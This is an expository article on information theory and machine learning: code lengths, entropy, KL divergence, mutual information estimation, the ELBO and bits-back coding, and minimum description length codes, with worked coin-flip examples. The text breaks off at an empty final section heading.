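# Information theory and machine learning: what entropy-based criteria explain about generalisation and model selection

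## Entropy, code length and generalisation

Information theory measures information by the number of binary digits, or bits, needed to record it. The field began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about telegraph and telephone signals. Machine learning fits models to data to predict further data. Information theory applies to these models when their predictions are probabilities. For example, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and an image classifier gives one to every possible label. Any such model can also be used to compress data, and the better it predicts the data, the smaller the compressed file.

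Models that predict probabilities usually learn by minimising the log loss (or cross-entropy loss), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the total log loss on a dataset is its size in bits when compressed using the model's probabilities. Some theories use this code length to choose between models, and others use it to explain why a model that did well on its training data also does well on new data.

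### Codes and probabilities

A lossless code turns each possible message into a string of 0s and 1s from which a receiver can recover the message exactly. Messages follow one another without commas, so the receiver must be able to tell where each codeword stops. A prefix code ensures this by allowing no codeword to be the beginning of another. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of three letters with codewords a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. If c were 01 instead, the code would break this rule, and the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

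Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality states how scarce. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all messages x. To see why, picture all binary strings as a tree that forks at each digit. A codeword of length L uses up the whole branch that grows from it, which is a fraction 2^(−L) of the tree. Branches of different codewords cannot overlap, so the fractions add up to at most one. In the three-letter example they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and nothing is left over. The converse holds too: for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code by taking free branches one after another, shortest codeword first.

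Every code defines a probability distribution, q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x. These values are positive and add up to one, or sometimes slightly less. Every distribution q also defines a code, with lengths −log₂ q(x) rounded up to whole numbers. Probable messages therefore get shorter codewords than improbable ones.

A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the model gave it probability 0.9, one bit if the probability was 0.5, and 6.64 bits if it was 0.01. With a uniform guess among ten classes, every label takes 3.32 bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use the uniform guess as a baseline for two standard image collections. Under it, the 60,000 training labels of MNIST (handwritten digits) take 199,000 bits, and the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) take 166,000.

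A symbol can contribute 0.15 bits to a code length, even though every codeword has a whole number of bits, because a code can treat a whole sequence as one message. Rounding up then adds at most one bit in total. Arithmetic coding does this in practice. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and continues until the sequence ends. The width of the last interval is the probability of the whole sequence, and specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂(width) bits. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the symbols. *Lossless Compression* (2025), a paper on time-series models, reports that the overhead is typically less than two bits for an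 entire sequence.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used large language models with arithmetic coding to compress data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. Chinchilla's figure excludes the size of the model, which the receiver is assumed to have already. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but including the parameters, at two bytes each, brought the total to about fourteen times the original gigabyte. Under the minimum description length principle, a statistician chooses the model that gives the shortest total description, which includes the description of the model itself.

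No code can shorten every string, because there are fewer than 2^(n−k) binary strings shorter than n − k bits. A code can therefore shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all n-bit strings by more than k bits. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. As Grünwald points out, this holds only for a code chosen before seeing the data. Afterwards, one can easily design a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword "1", so the saving is not evidence of any regularity in the data.

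### Entropy, and what a wrong model adds

Suppose a source produces symbol x with probability p(x). A code matched to p has the average length

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which Shannon named the entropy of the source. It measures how uncertain the next symbol is. Entropy is zero when one symbol is certain, and for n symbols it is largest, at log₂ n, when all are equally likely. Shannon's own example has four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 achieve exactly that average, against two bits for a code that ignores the frequencies.

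In practice nobody knows p, and the code comes from a model q. Its average length on data from p is the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

This is the expected log loss of the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of it that comes from using the wrong distribution:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

Since −log₂ q(x) equals −log₂ p(x) + log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], averaging both sides over p gives

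H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

With a uniform q, Shannon's four letters cost 2 bits each: 1.75 of entropy and 0.25 of divergence.

The divergence is never negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of log₂ [q(x)/p(x)] under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q(x)/p(x). The latter average is a sum of q-probabilities, so it is at most one and its logarithm is at most zero. The first average is −D(p‖q), so D(p‖q) ≥ 0, with equality only when q = p. Therefore no model, whatever its size or training, has an expected log loss below the entropy of the source. For a model that predicts from an input or context, the lower bound is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known, and a more informative input reduces it.

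The KL divergence depends on which distribution is the true one, so it is not strictly a distance. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a code built for a fair coin uses an average of 0.53 more bits per toss than the best code. The excess is 0.74 bits when the coin is fair and the code is built for the biased one. If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, the code length is infinite.

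A measured loss doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence, and for most interesting data the entropy is unknown. English is the classic case. Shannon later asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and estimated the entropy at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, recount this history and still treat the true rate as unknown. Language models can only bound it from above, since their code length includes some divergence. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the code length of web text under four such models and found it still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. Poems needed more bits per character and did seem to level off. Nobody therefore knows how much of a language model's loss on web text a better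 model could remove.

### Mutual information

Knowing one thing often makes another easier to predict. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution p(x, y) to the product p(x)p(y), which is the joint distribution X and Y would have if they were independent. It is therefore zero exactly when they are independent, and it is symmetric in X and Y.

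Shannon illustrated the idea with a noisy line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and corrupts one in a hundred. The line transmits information at 919 bits a second, rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong and so remains uncertain about each digit received, by 0.081 bits. If noise corrupted half the digits, the other half would still be correct by chance, but the mutual information would be zero.

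For a classifier, X is the image and Y the label. Blier and Ollivier note that any code for the labels can save, on average, at most the mutual information I(X;Y) relative to H(Y). With ten equally common classes and images that fully determine the label, a perfect model could save all 3.32 bits per label. If the labels are assigned at random, no saving is possible. Mutual information also applies to less obvious pairs, such as a network's weights and its training data.

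### Training loss and test loss

The entropy floor applies to the average loss over the source, so a model can easily go below it on a finite dataset. A network that has memorised 50,000 labels and gives each one probability 1 has a loss of zero bits on those labels, even if they were produced by coin tosses. Low loss on training data is therefore weak evidence of learning, and we need separate terms for loss on training data and loss on new data.

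The training loss is the model's average loss on the n examples it learned from. Its expected loss on a new example from the same source is called the risk or population loss. Computing the population loss requires knowing the source, so practitioners estimate it with the test loss, which is the average loss on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) uses this signed definition. The population loss is then the sum of the training loss, which can be computed, and the gap, which theory has to bound. A model with a small gap can still be poor. For example, guessing uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 3.32 bits on both training and new data, so its gap is zero.

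Papers usually report classification results as error rates, the share of wrong labels, rather than as log loss in bits. If a classifier's top choice is wrong, it gave the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss on that example is at least one bit. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average log loss in bits, though it can be far below it.

A model overfits when it fits accidents in the training data at the expense of new data. Grünwald's example is a scatter of n points with different x-values. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point, but it typically predicts further points badly because it also fits the random noise in each measurement. A straight line may underfit, meaning that it is too rigid to fit even the real pattern. A cubic with small errors may do better than either. Model selection means choosing the degree or, more generally, the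 model class, which is a family of distributions indexed by parameters, such as all settings of one network's weights. Training loss alone is not enough to choose the degree, because the polynomials of degree up to 20 include every cubic and so always fit the training data at least as well.

All of this assumes that training examples and new examples come from the same source. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain that this usually means they are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not know. The distribution may have any form, and its labels may be noisy. Handwritten digits collected from many people fit the assumption well. Drug discovery data does not, because laboratory tests are expensive and chemists pick by hand the few compounds they label. Those compounds are not a random sample of the ones a model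 will later face. The assumption also fails for many time series, and for any source that changes between training and use.

### Three claims about short descriptions

The common explanation that neural networks generalise because they compress combines three claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

One can prove that a model with a short description that fits a large training set well will probably have low test error. Few models have short descriptions in a code fixed before seeing the data, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large training set by luck. A model that is short and fits well has therefore probably captured a real regularity in the source. Blier and Ollivier cite earlier work showing that any compression scheme leads to a bound on the generalisation gap. The argument does not require the world to be simple. Grünwald states that preferring short descriptions is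 a strategy, useful even in a complicated environment, and does not involve believing that simpler models are more likely to be true. But the guarantee is only useful for a network that has a short description.

*Trained networks have short descriptions.* The evidence for this claim has to come from measurement, and any measured length is only an upper bound, because a better code may be much shorter. A crude code that stores each parameter at the standard 32 bits needs 32 million bits for a network with a million parameters. Blier and Ollivier put this at 200 times the number of bits needed to send the CIFAR10 labels if all classes are treated as equally likely. The length of the shortest program that outputs the network, its Kolmogorov complexity, would show how short the description can be, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

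*Training selects networks because they are short.* This causal claim could be false even if the other two were true. Training might favour small weights, which might happen to go with short descriptions. Or almost every network that fits the data might have a short description, leaving training little to select. To test the claim, researchers have to compare networks that fit the same training data equally well and find out whether description length itself, rather than something correlated with it, accounts for which of them training returns.

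## Learning objectives that are information quantities

Training a model means minimising or maximising an objective, a number that depends on the model and the data. Many common objectives are entropies, KL divergences or mutual informations, or bounds on these. Once we know which quantity an objective is, we can work out which model optimises it when no available model is perfect, and what it does not measure.

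### Maximum likelihood and the two directions of KL divergence

Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so the rule amounts to minimising the average log loss on the training data. Let p̂ be the distribution that gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n. The average log loss of a model q is then

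H(p̂, q) = H(p̂) + D(p̂‖q).

The entropy of the empirical distribution, H(p̂), does not depend on the model, so maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. As the amount of data grows, p̂ approaches the source p and the objective approaches the cross-entropy H(p, q). This cross-entropy is lowest when q = p, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) restate in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

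If the model class does not contain p, the direction of the divergence matters. D(p‖q) averages over what the source produces, so it is large when the model gives low probability to something common. The reverse divergence, D(q‖p), averages over what the model produces, so it is large when the model often generates something the source rarely produces.

Suppose the source is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −4 and 4, each with standard deviation 1, and the model must be a single normal distribution. A wide model can cover both peaks, while a narrow one can match one peak and miss the other.

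| Model | D(p‖q) | D(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: centre 0, standard deviation 4.12 | 1.04 bits | 3.03 bits |
| Narrow: centre 4, standard deviation 1 | 22.1 bits | 1.00 bit |

Maximum likelihood selects the wide model, whose density is highest at 0, where the source produces almost nothing. About 37% of the wide model's samples fall between −2 and 2, compared with 2% of the source's. Minimising reverse KL selects the narrow model, which produces only realistic samples but misses half of the source's distribution.

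Maximum likelihood needs only samples from the source, because the part of D(p‖q) that depends on the model is an average of −log₂ q(x) over those samples. Reverse KL needs the value of p(x) at points the model generates, and nobody knows that value for photographs or text. Reverse KL is practical when the formula for p is known, at least up to a constant factor.

### Maximum entropy

Sometimes we know only a few averages of a distribution. For example, we might know only that a die's long-run average is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die. Many distributions over the six faces have that average. Under the maximum entropy principle, we choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the least predictable one consistent with what we know.

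In general, the constraints fix the averages of some functions f₁, f₂, … at values F₁, F₂, …. To maximise −Σ p(x) ln p(x) under these constraints, introduce a multiplier λᵢ for each average and a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

−ln p(x) − 1 + Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x) + μ = 0,

and therefore

p(x) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x)) / Z(λ),

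where Z(λ) is the sum of the exponentials over all x. The multipliers take whatever values make the averages correct. For the die, p(k) is proportional to e^(0.371k), which gives the six faces probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The entropy is 2.33 bits, against 2.58 for a fair die.

To confirm that this is a maximum, take any other distribution r with the same averages. The log loss of p is ln Z(λ) − Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x), which depends on x only through the constrained functions, so its average is H(p) under both r and p. Hence D(r‖p) = H(p) − H(r), and since a divergence is never negative, r cannot have the higher entropy. In coding terms, the same calculation shows that a code built for p has the same expected length on every source that satisfies the constraints. Any other code has a longer expected length if the source is p.

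Maximum likelihood leads to the same distribution. If we start with the exponential formula and fit the λᵢ to data in which the functions have averages F̂ᵢ, the average log loss is ln Z(λ) − Σ λᵢ F̂ᵢ. Its derivative with respect to λᵢ is the model's average of fᵢ minus F̂ᵢ, so the loss is lowest when the two averages agree for every i. The best-fitting member of the exponential family is therefore the maximum entropy distribution with the data's averages, whose entropy equals the lowest loss. This relation is the duality between maximum likelihood and maximum entropy.

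A normal distribution is the maximum entropy distribution for a given mean and variance, so the wide model above has the same standard deviation as the two-peaked source, 4.12. Mean and variance don't specify the number of peaks, so the fitted model has only one. The maximum entropy principle gives the least committed distribution for a list of averages, but it doesn't determine which averages to include.

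### The ELBO

Many models explain each observation x by a hidden, or latent, variable z. For a handwritten digit, z might describe the slant and thickness of the strokes. The model draws z from a prior p(z) and then x from p(x|z), so p(x) = Σ_z p(z)p(x|z). This sum (or integral, if z is continuous) usually takes too much computation to evaluate, so the likelihood can't be maximised directly.

The usual remedy is to choose a manageable distribution q(z) over the latent variable and maximise

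ELBO = E_q[log₂ p(x, z) − log₂ q(z)],

where E_q is the average over z drawn from q. The name stands for evidence lower bound, the evidence being log₂ p(x). Writing p(x, z) as p(x)p(z|x) and rearranging gives the identity that *Bit-Swap* (2019), a paper on compression with latent variables, takes as its starting point:

log₂ p(x) = ELBO + D(q(z)‖p(z|x)).

The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is at most log₂ p(x). It reaches that value when q is the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of z given the observation. The divergence is a reverse KL, so if the posterior has two separate peaks and q can have only one, q tends to fit one of them. The calculation is feasible because p(x, z) is the posterior times p(x), which does not depend on z.

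Splitting p(x, z) into p(z)p(x|z) instead shows what the objective costs:

−ELBO = D(q(z)‖p(z)) + E_q[−log₂ p(x|z)].

The second term is the expected code length of x once the receiver has z. The first term resembles the code length of z, but it is smaller than the number of bits the obvious scheme uses to send z. In that scheme, the sender picks the best z, transmits it with a code built from the prior, and then sends x. *Lossless compression with state space models using bits back coding* (2021) explains that this is wasteful because a receiver who has decoded x can repeat the sender's search for the best z, so the sender has in effect sent z twice.

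### The bits-back argument

The bits-back argument removes this waste. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits it first to Wallace in 1990. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied it to neural networks, with the weights as the latent variable. In this setting, the sender has a training set of inputs and correct outputs and wants to transmit the outputs to a receiver who has only the inputs.

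1. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and a prior distribution P for each weight.
2. The sender trains the network. The result is a distribution Q for each weight, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single value.
3. The sender takes a string of random bits and uses it to draw a precise value w from Q, to within a tiny tolerance t. The draw uses up −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) random bits.
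4. The sender transmits w with a code built from P, at a cost of −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, and then transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights.
5. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and corrects its errors, which yields the correct outputs.
6. The receiver now has the whole training set, so they can run the same learning algorithm and obtain the same Q. From Q and w they work out which random bits the sender used in step 3.

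The receiver also recovers the random bits, which could have been part of another message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the description length. The net description length of a weight is log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)], which averages D(Q‖P) and doesn't depend on the tolerance. For example, if P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, sending the weight to a tolerance of about one millionth takes 22.1 bits on average. The receiver recovers 18.7 of these, so the net description length is 3.3 bits.

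Adding the expected code length of the errors gives exactly the negative ELBO. Training has to balance the two lengths, because a less precise weight takes fewer bits to send but makes the network's outputs noisier, so the errors take more bits. By the same identity as before, the total is never shorter than the code length obtained by averaging the model over its prior. Blier and Ollivier measured this total for image classifiers and found it well above the length another code achieves.

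*Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) applied the description-length objective to autoencoders, networks that convert an input into a representation and back into an approximate copy. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) presented a working coder for the modern version, the variational autoencoder. Each compressed image supplies the "random" bits for the next. This requires a coder that works like a stack and reads back the most recent symbol first, whereas arithmetic coding reads symbols in their original order. On test images of handwritten digits, the negative ELBO was 1.39 bits per pixel and the compressed files took 1.41, not counting the size of the network, compared with 2.79 for PNG.

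The 1% discrepancy comes from practical details such as rounding. Because q is imperfect, the code also uses extra bits, which the ELBO already includes. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of extra bits as the KL divergence between q and the true posterior, and shows how tighter bounds can reduce it towards zero.

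### Contrastive learning and its ceiling

Some methods are designed to learn a useful representation of the data without modelling all of it. The information bottleneck limits how much information a representation keeps about its input. Contrastive learning is designed to increase the mutual information between representations of two related things, such as two crops of one photograph. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, the best-known contrastive objective.

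InfoNCE is the log loss on a multiple-choice question. Given one item c and N candidates, the model must pick out the candidate x that truly belongs with c. The other N − 1 candidates, called negatives, come from elsewhere in the data. A scoring function, the critic, gives each candidate a positive score, and the candidate's share of the total is its predicted probability. If L is the average loss, then

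I(x; c) ≥ log₂ N − L.

A blind guess has a loss of log₂ N bits, so the model reduces the loss by log₂ N − L. This reduction cannot exceed the mutual information between the answer's position and the model's inputs. That mutual information is at most I(x; c), because the candidates alone do not reveal the position and c is related to them only through its true partner. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first exact proof of this bound, where the original derivation had used an approximation.

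Since L cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. With 4,096 candidates the limit is 12 bits, however large the true mutual information is, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates. The estimate can be too low even when the true value is within this limit. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that InfoNCE is a tight bound on a different divergence, which is smaller than the mutual information for any finite number of candidates. In one example the true value is 2 bits. InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, where the limit is also 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with 64.

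In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the dependence on batch size by also matching the individual features of two representations. The ceiling for this objective depends on the number of features and is lowered by a penalty when features depend on one another. Combining this objective with the sample-wise one gave better representations than either alone. The penalty is too hard to compute during training, so training optimises only the two losses.

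### Why nobody can certify high mutual information

Other estimators have no such ceiling, but Poole and colleagues found that their estimates vary widely when mutual information is high. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the problem is general. If a method computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution, then with probability at least 96% the bound it gives is at most 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. With a million samples, such a method can therefore certify no more than about 47 bits.

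The reason is similar to the birthday problem. Suppose a sample of N documents contains no repeats. A source that picks uniformly from only 100N² documents would produce a sample without repeats more than 99% of the time, and its entropy is just 2 log₂ N + 6.6 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that must also be correct for this source cannot report much more than that, even if the real source has far more documents to choose from.

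Good estimates are possible without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos estimated mutual information by training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second loss from the first. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. On artificial data with 153 bits of mutual information, they obtained 150, while InfoNCE with batches of 128 gave 7. They estimated 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. InfoNCE would need about 30 quadrillion candidates to reach that figure.

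More recent work makes assumptions about the data instead of seeking a guarantee for every distribution. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable neural estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples, provided that the dependence lies in a few latent dimensions. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) finds that, with unlimited data, estimates generally level off at the true value once the network's representation has enough dimensions. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, which applies only to guarantees that do not assume low-dimensional dependence or anything similar. A given set of photographs or documents may not satisfy that assumption.

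### Tighter bounds and better representations

If contrastive learning worked because it maximises mutual information, better maximisation should give better representations. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested this with handwritten digits cut into top and bottom halves. They trained encoders (networks that produce the representations) to maximise estimated mutual information between the halves, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier using the raw pixels was right about 85% of the time.

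Tschannen and colleagues trained encoders that were invertible by design. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information was at its maximum before training and could not change. The estimated mutual information and the classification accuracy still rose during training. The researchers also trained an invertible encoder to be bad for classification. Its accuracy fell below that of raw pixels, even though the mutual information remained at its maximum.

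A second comparison varied the critic. With one of the two estimators, a more flexible critic gave a tighter bound but representations that barely beat raw pixels, while the simplest critic gave the loosest bound and the best accuracy. The encoder also mattered, since convolutional encoders gave clearly better representations than fully connected ones trained to the same value of the bound.

These are small experiments on an easy dataset, but Ryu and colleagues later found something similar on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They corrected InfoNCE so that it estimates mutual information much more accurately. Classification accuracy was 65.74% with the correction and 65.98% without it. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning how strongly particular pairs go together, and does not require an accurate estimate of mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues suggest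 a related explanation, that InfoNCE places representations of related items closer together than those of unrelated ones. Both explanations depend on the form of the critic and the encoder, which mutual information does not describe.

Maximum likelihood and the ELBO have the same limitation. If q can be any distribution, q = p̂ minimises D(p̂‖q), but it only memorises the training examples. The ELBO penalises information in the weights, yet Hinton and van Camp found that this penalty alone was not enough. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules to predict how effective each molecule was. When they increased the penalty gradually during training, the network's squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. When they applied the full penalty from the start, the network learned only to output the average. This useless solution had the shortest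 total description, which they called a "serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of coding the weights. Knowing that an objective is a code length or a mutual information is therefore not enough to explain why optimising it leads to good predictions on new data. An explanation must also account for the model class, the code for the models and the training algorithm.

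## Encoding data with a whole family of models

A single distribution defines a code, but model selection compares whole classes of models, such as all straight lines against all cubics, so it needs a code length for each class. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) proposed choosing the model with which a time series can be written down in the fewest digits. This criterion selects both the model's structure, such as its number of parameters, and the parameter values. It grew into the minimum description length (MDL) principle.

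Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 70 heads. One explanation is a fair coin, and the other is the class of all coins, where the probability of heads, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1. The fair-coin code uses one bit per flip, so it needs 100 bits for any sequence. The best-fitting coin in the larger class has θ = 0.7, and a code built for it needs 88.1 bits. Even with 55 heads, a code built for the best-fitting coin would need slightly fewer bits than the fair-coin code, at 99.3. The best fit in the larger class can never need more bits than the fair coin, because the fair coin belongs to that class.

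### Why the best fit is not a code length

The 88.1 bits are not the length of a complete description, because the receiver doesn't know which coin the sender used. Let θ̂(x) be the parameter that gives the data x the highest probability. If −log₂ p(x|θ̂(x)) were a code length for every x, the Kraft inequality would require the probabilities p(x|θ̂(x)), summed over all x, to be at most one.

For two coin flips, the highest probabilities that any coin gives each sequence add up to more than 1. A coin that always lands heads gives two heads probability 1, and a coin that always lands tails does the same for two tails. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best coin is fair and gives probability 1/4. The sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.5. For 100 flips it is 13.2. The sum exceeds 1 in any class with at least two different distributions, because the probabilities from one member add up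 to 1 and another member gives some datasets a higher probability.

The best we can hope for is a code that is nearly as short as the best fit on every dataset. Such a code is universal for the class. Its regret on data x is the number of extra bits it needs:

regret(x) = L(x) − [−log₂ p(x|θ̂(x))].

Rissanen brought four kinds of universal code into the theory of MDL.

### Two-part codes

The oldest of these codes, from Rissanen's 1978 paper, first describes a parameter value and then describes the data with the code for that value:

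L(x) = min over θ of [L(θ) − log₂ p(x|θ)].

Since no code can list every real number, the sender and receiver agree on a grid of allowed values. For 100 flips, the best-fitting θ is always one of the 101 fractions 0/100, 1/100, …, 100/100. Naming one of them takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, which brings the total for 70 heads to 94.8 bits.

A coarser grid can shorten the total code length. Grünwald uses nine coins, with θ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and naming one of them takes only 3.2 bits. The total for 70 heads in 100 flips falls to 91.3 bits. However, if all 100 flips are heads, the closest coin on this grid is 0.9 and the total is 18.4 bits, compared with 6.7 on the finer grid.

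Rissanen worked out the best spacing for large samples, as the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* (Roos, 2016) recounts. Near the best fit, θ̂, the total log loss rises roughly as n times the squared distance from θ̂. An error much smaller than 1/√n therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while each halving of the spacing requires another bit per parameter. With a spacing of about 1/√n, each parameter takes about log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits, so k parameters take about (k/2) log₂ n bits.

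### Mixture codes

A Bayesian mixture code doesn't name a parameter value. It averages the probabilities from all members of the class, weighted by a prior w(θ):

p(x) = ∫ p(x|θ) w(θ) dθ.

The mixture code averages the likelihood over the prior to give the marginal likelihood, and the code length is minus its logarithm. If the prior puts its weight on a grid, the average is a sum over the grid points of prior times likelihood. The mixture code is then never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because the two-part code uses only the largest term, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

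For the coin with a uniform prior, the mixture gives each number of heads the same probability, 1/101, and divides it equally among the sequences with that number. For 70 heads the code length is 91.3 bits, 3.5 bits shorter than the two-part code with 101 values. The two-part code wastes bits because a receiver who has decoded θ = 0.7 already knows that there are exactly 70 heads, yet the code for the 0.7 coin still reserves codewords for sequences with every other number of heads. That code gives only 8.7% of its probability to sequences with exactly 70.

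### Prequential codes

In 1984, Dawid and Rissanen each proposed a code that learns as it goes. It predicts each item with parameters estimated from the earlier items only:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π p(xᵢ | θ̆(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where Π denotes a product over all the items and θ̆ is the estimator. The code length is the sum of the log losses of these predictions. The receiver can repeat every estimate, having already decoded the items it depends on, so the sender never has to transmit a parameter.

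The maximum likelihood estimate is a poor choice of θ̆ for coins. After two tails, it assigns heads a probability of zero, so the code length is infinite if the third flip is heads. The usual remedy is to add imaginary flips to the counts. With one extra head and one extra tail, the predicted probability of heads after m flips with h heads is (h + 1)/(m + 2). This rule, which Laplace advocated, gives the same code lengths as the mixture with a uniform prior. With half a head and half a tail, the prediction is (h + ½)/(m + 1), and the code lengths match those of a mixture with Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)).

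Any distribution over whole sequences can predict a sequence one item at a time by conditioning on the earlier items, and its total log loss is the code length of the sequence. MDL therefore selects the class with the lowest total loss when predicting each item from those before it. This helps to explain why MDL guards against overfitting, since memorising the first fifty items does not help a model predict the fifty-first.

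Prequential codes are often the easiest to compute, but their guarantees are weaker when the source is outside the class. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reports that, for a one-parameter class, the expected regret then grows as ½ log₂ n times the ratio of the source's variance to that of the closest member of the class. If the source has twice the variance, the regret grows twice as fast. In general, no estimator that always returns a member of the class can avoid this faster growth, but slightly flattening the estimator's predictions can.

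### The smallest worst-case regret

The fourth code starts from the best-fit probabilities, which add up to too much, and divides them by their sum:

p(x) = p(x|θ̂(x)) / Σ_y p(y|θ̂(y)),

where y runs over all possible datasets of the same size. This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. It comes from Shtar'kov (1987), in *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, who wanted a bound on the extra length that would hold for every single message instead of on average. Rissanen made it central to MDL in 1996.

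The regret of the NML code is the logarithm of the sum,

COMP = log₂ Σ_y p(y|θ̂(y)),

on every dataset. This quantity is the parametric complexity of the class. For 100 coin flips it is log₂ 13.2 = 3.7 bits.

No other code has a worst-case regret as low as the NML code's. Any other distribution q must give some dataset a lower probability than NML does, because both distributions sum to one. On that dataset, the code for q is longer than the NML code, so its regret is above COMP.

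The table gives the code lengths in bits for three possible results of 100 flips. It includes the best-fitting coin for comparison, although that coin doesn't give a code.

| Code | 55 heads | 70 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best-fitting coin (not a code) | 99.3 | 88.1 | 0 |
| Two-part, 101 values | 105.9 | 94.8 | 6.7 |
| Two-part, nine values | 103.2 | 91.3 | 18.4 |
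| Mixture, uniform prior | 102.3 | 91.3 | 6.7 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 102.9 | 91.8 | 4.1 |
| NML | 103.0 | 91.9 | 3.7 |

For 70 heads, the uniform mixture gives a code 0.6 bits shorter than NML does, but for 100 heads its code is 2.9 bits longer. NML is the best choice only if the goal is to minimise the worst-case regret.

NML also has the practical drawback that the sender must know in advance how many items there will be. In a two-flip experiment, it gives two heads probability 1/2.5 = 0.4, but in a three-flip experiment, it gives heads on the first two flips probability 0.397. The probability of the same two flips therefore depends on how many flips the experiment will have. Mixture codes with a fixed prior don't have this problem.

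### Choosing between the two coins

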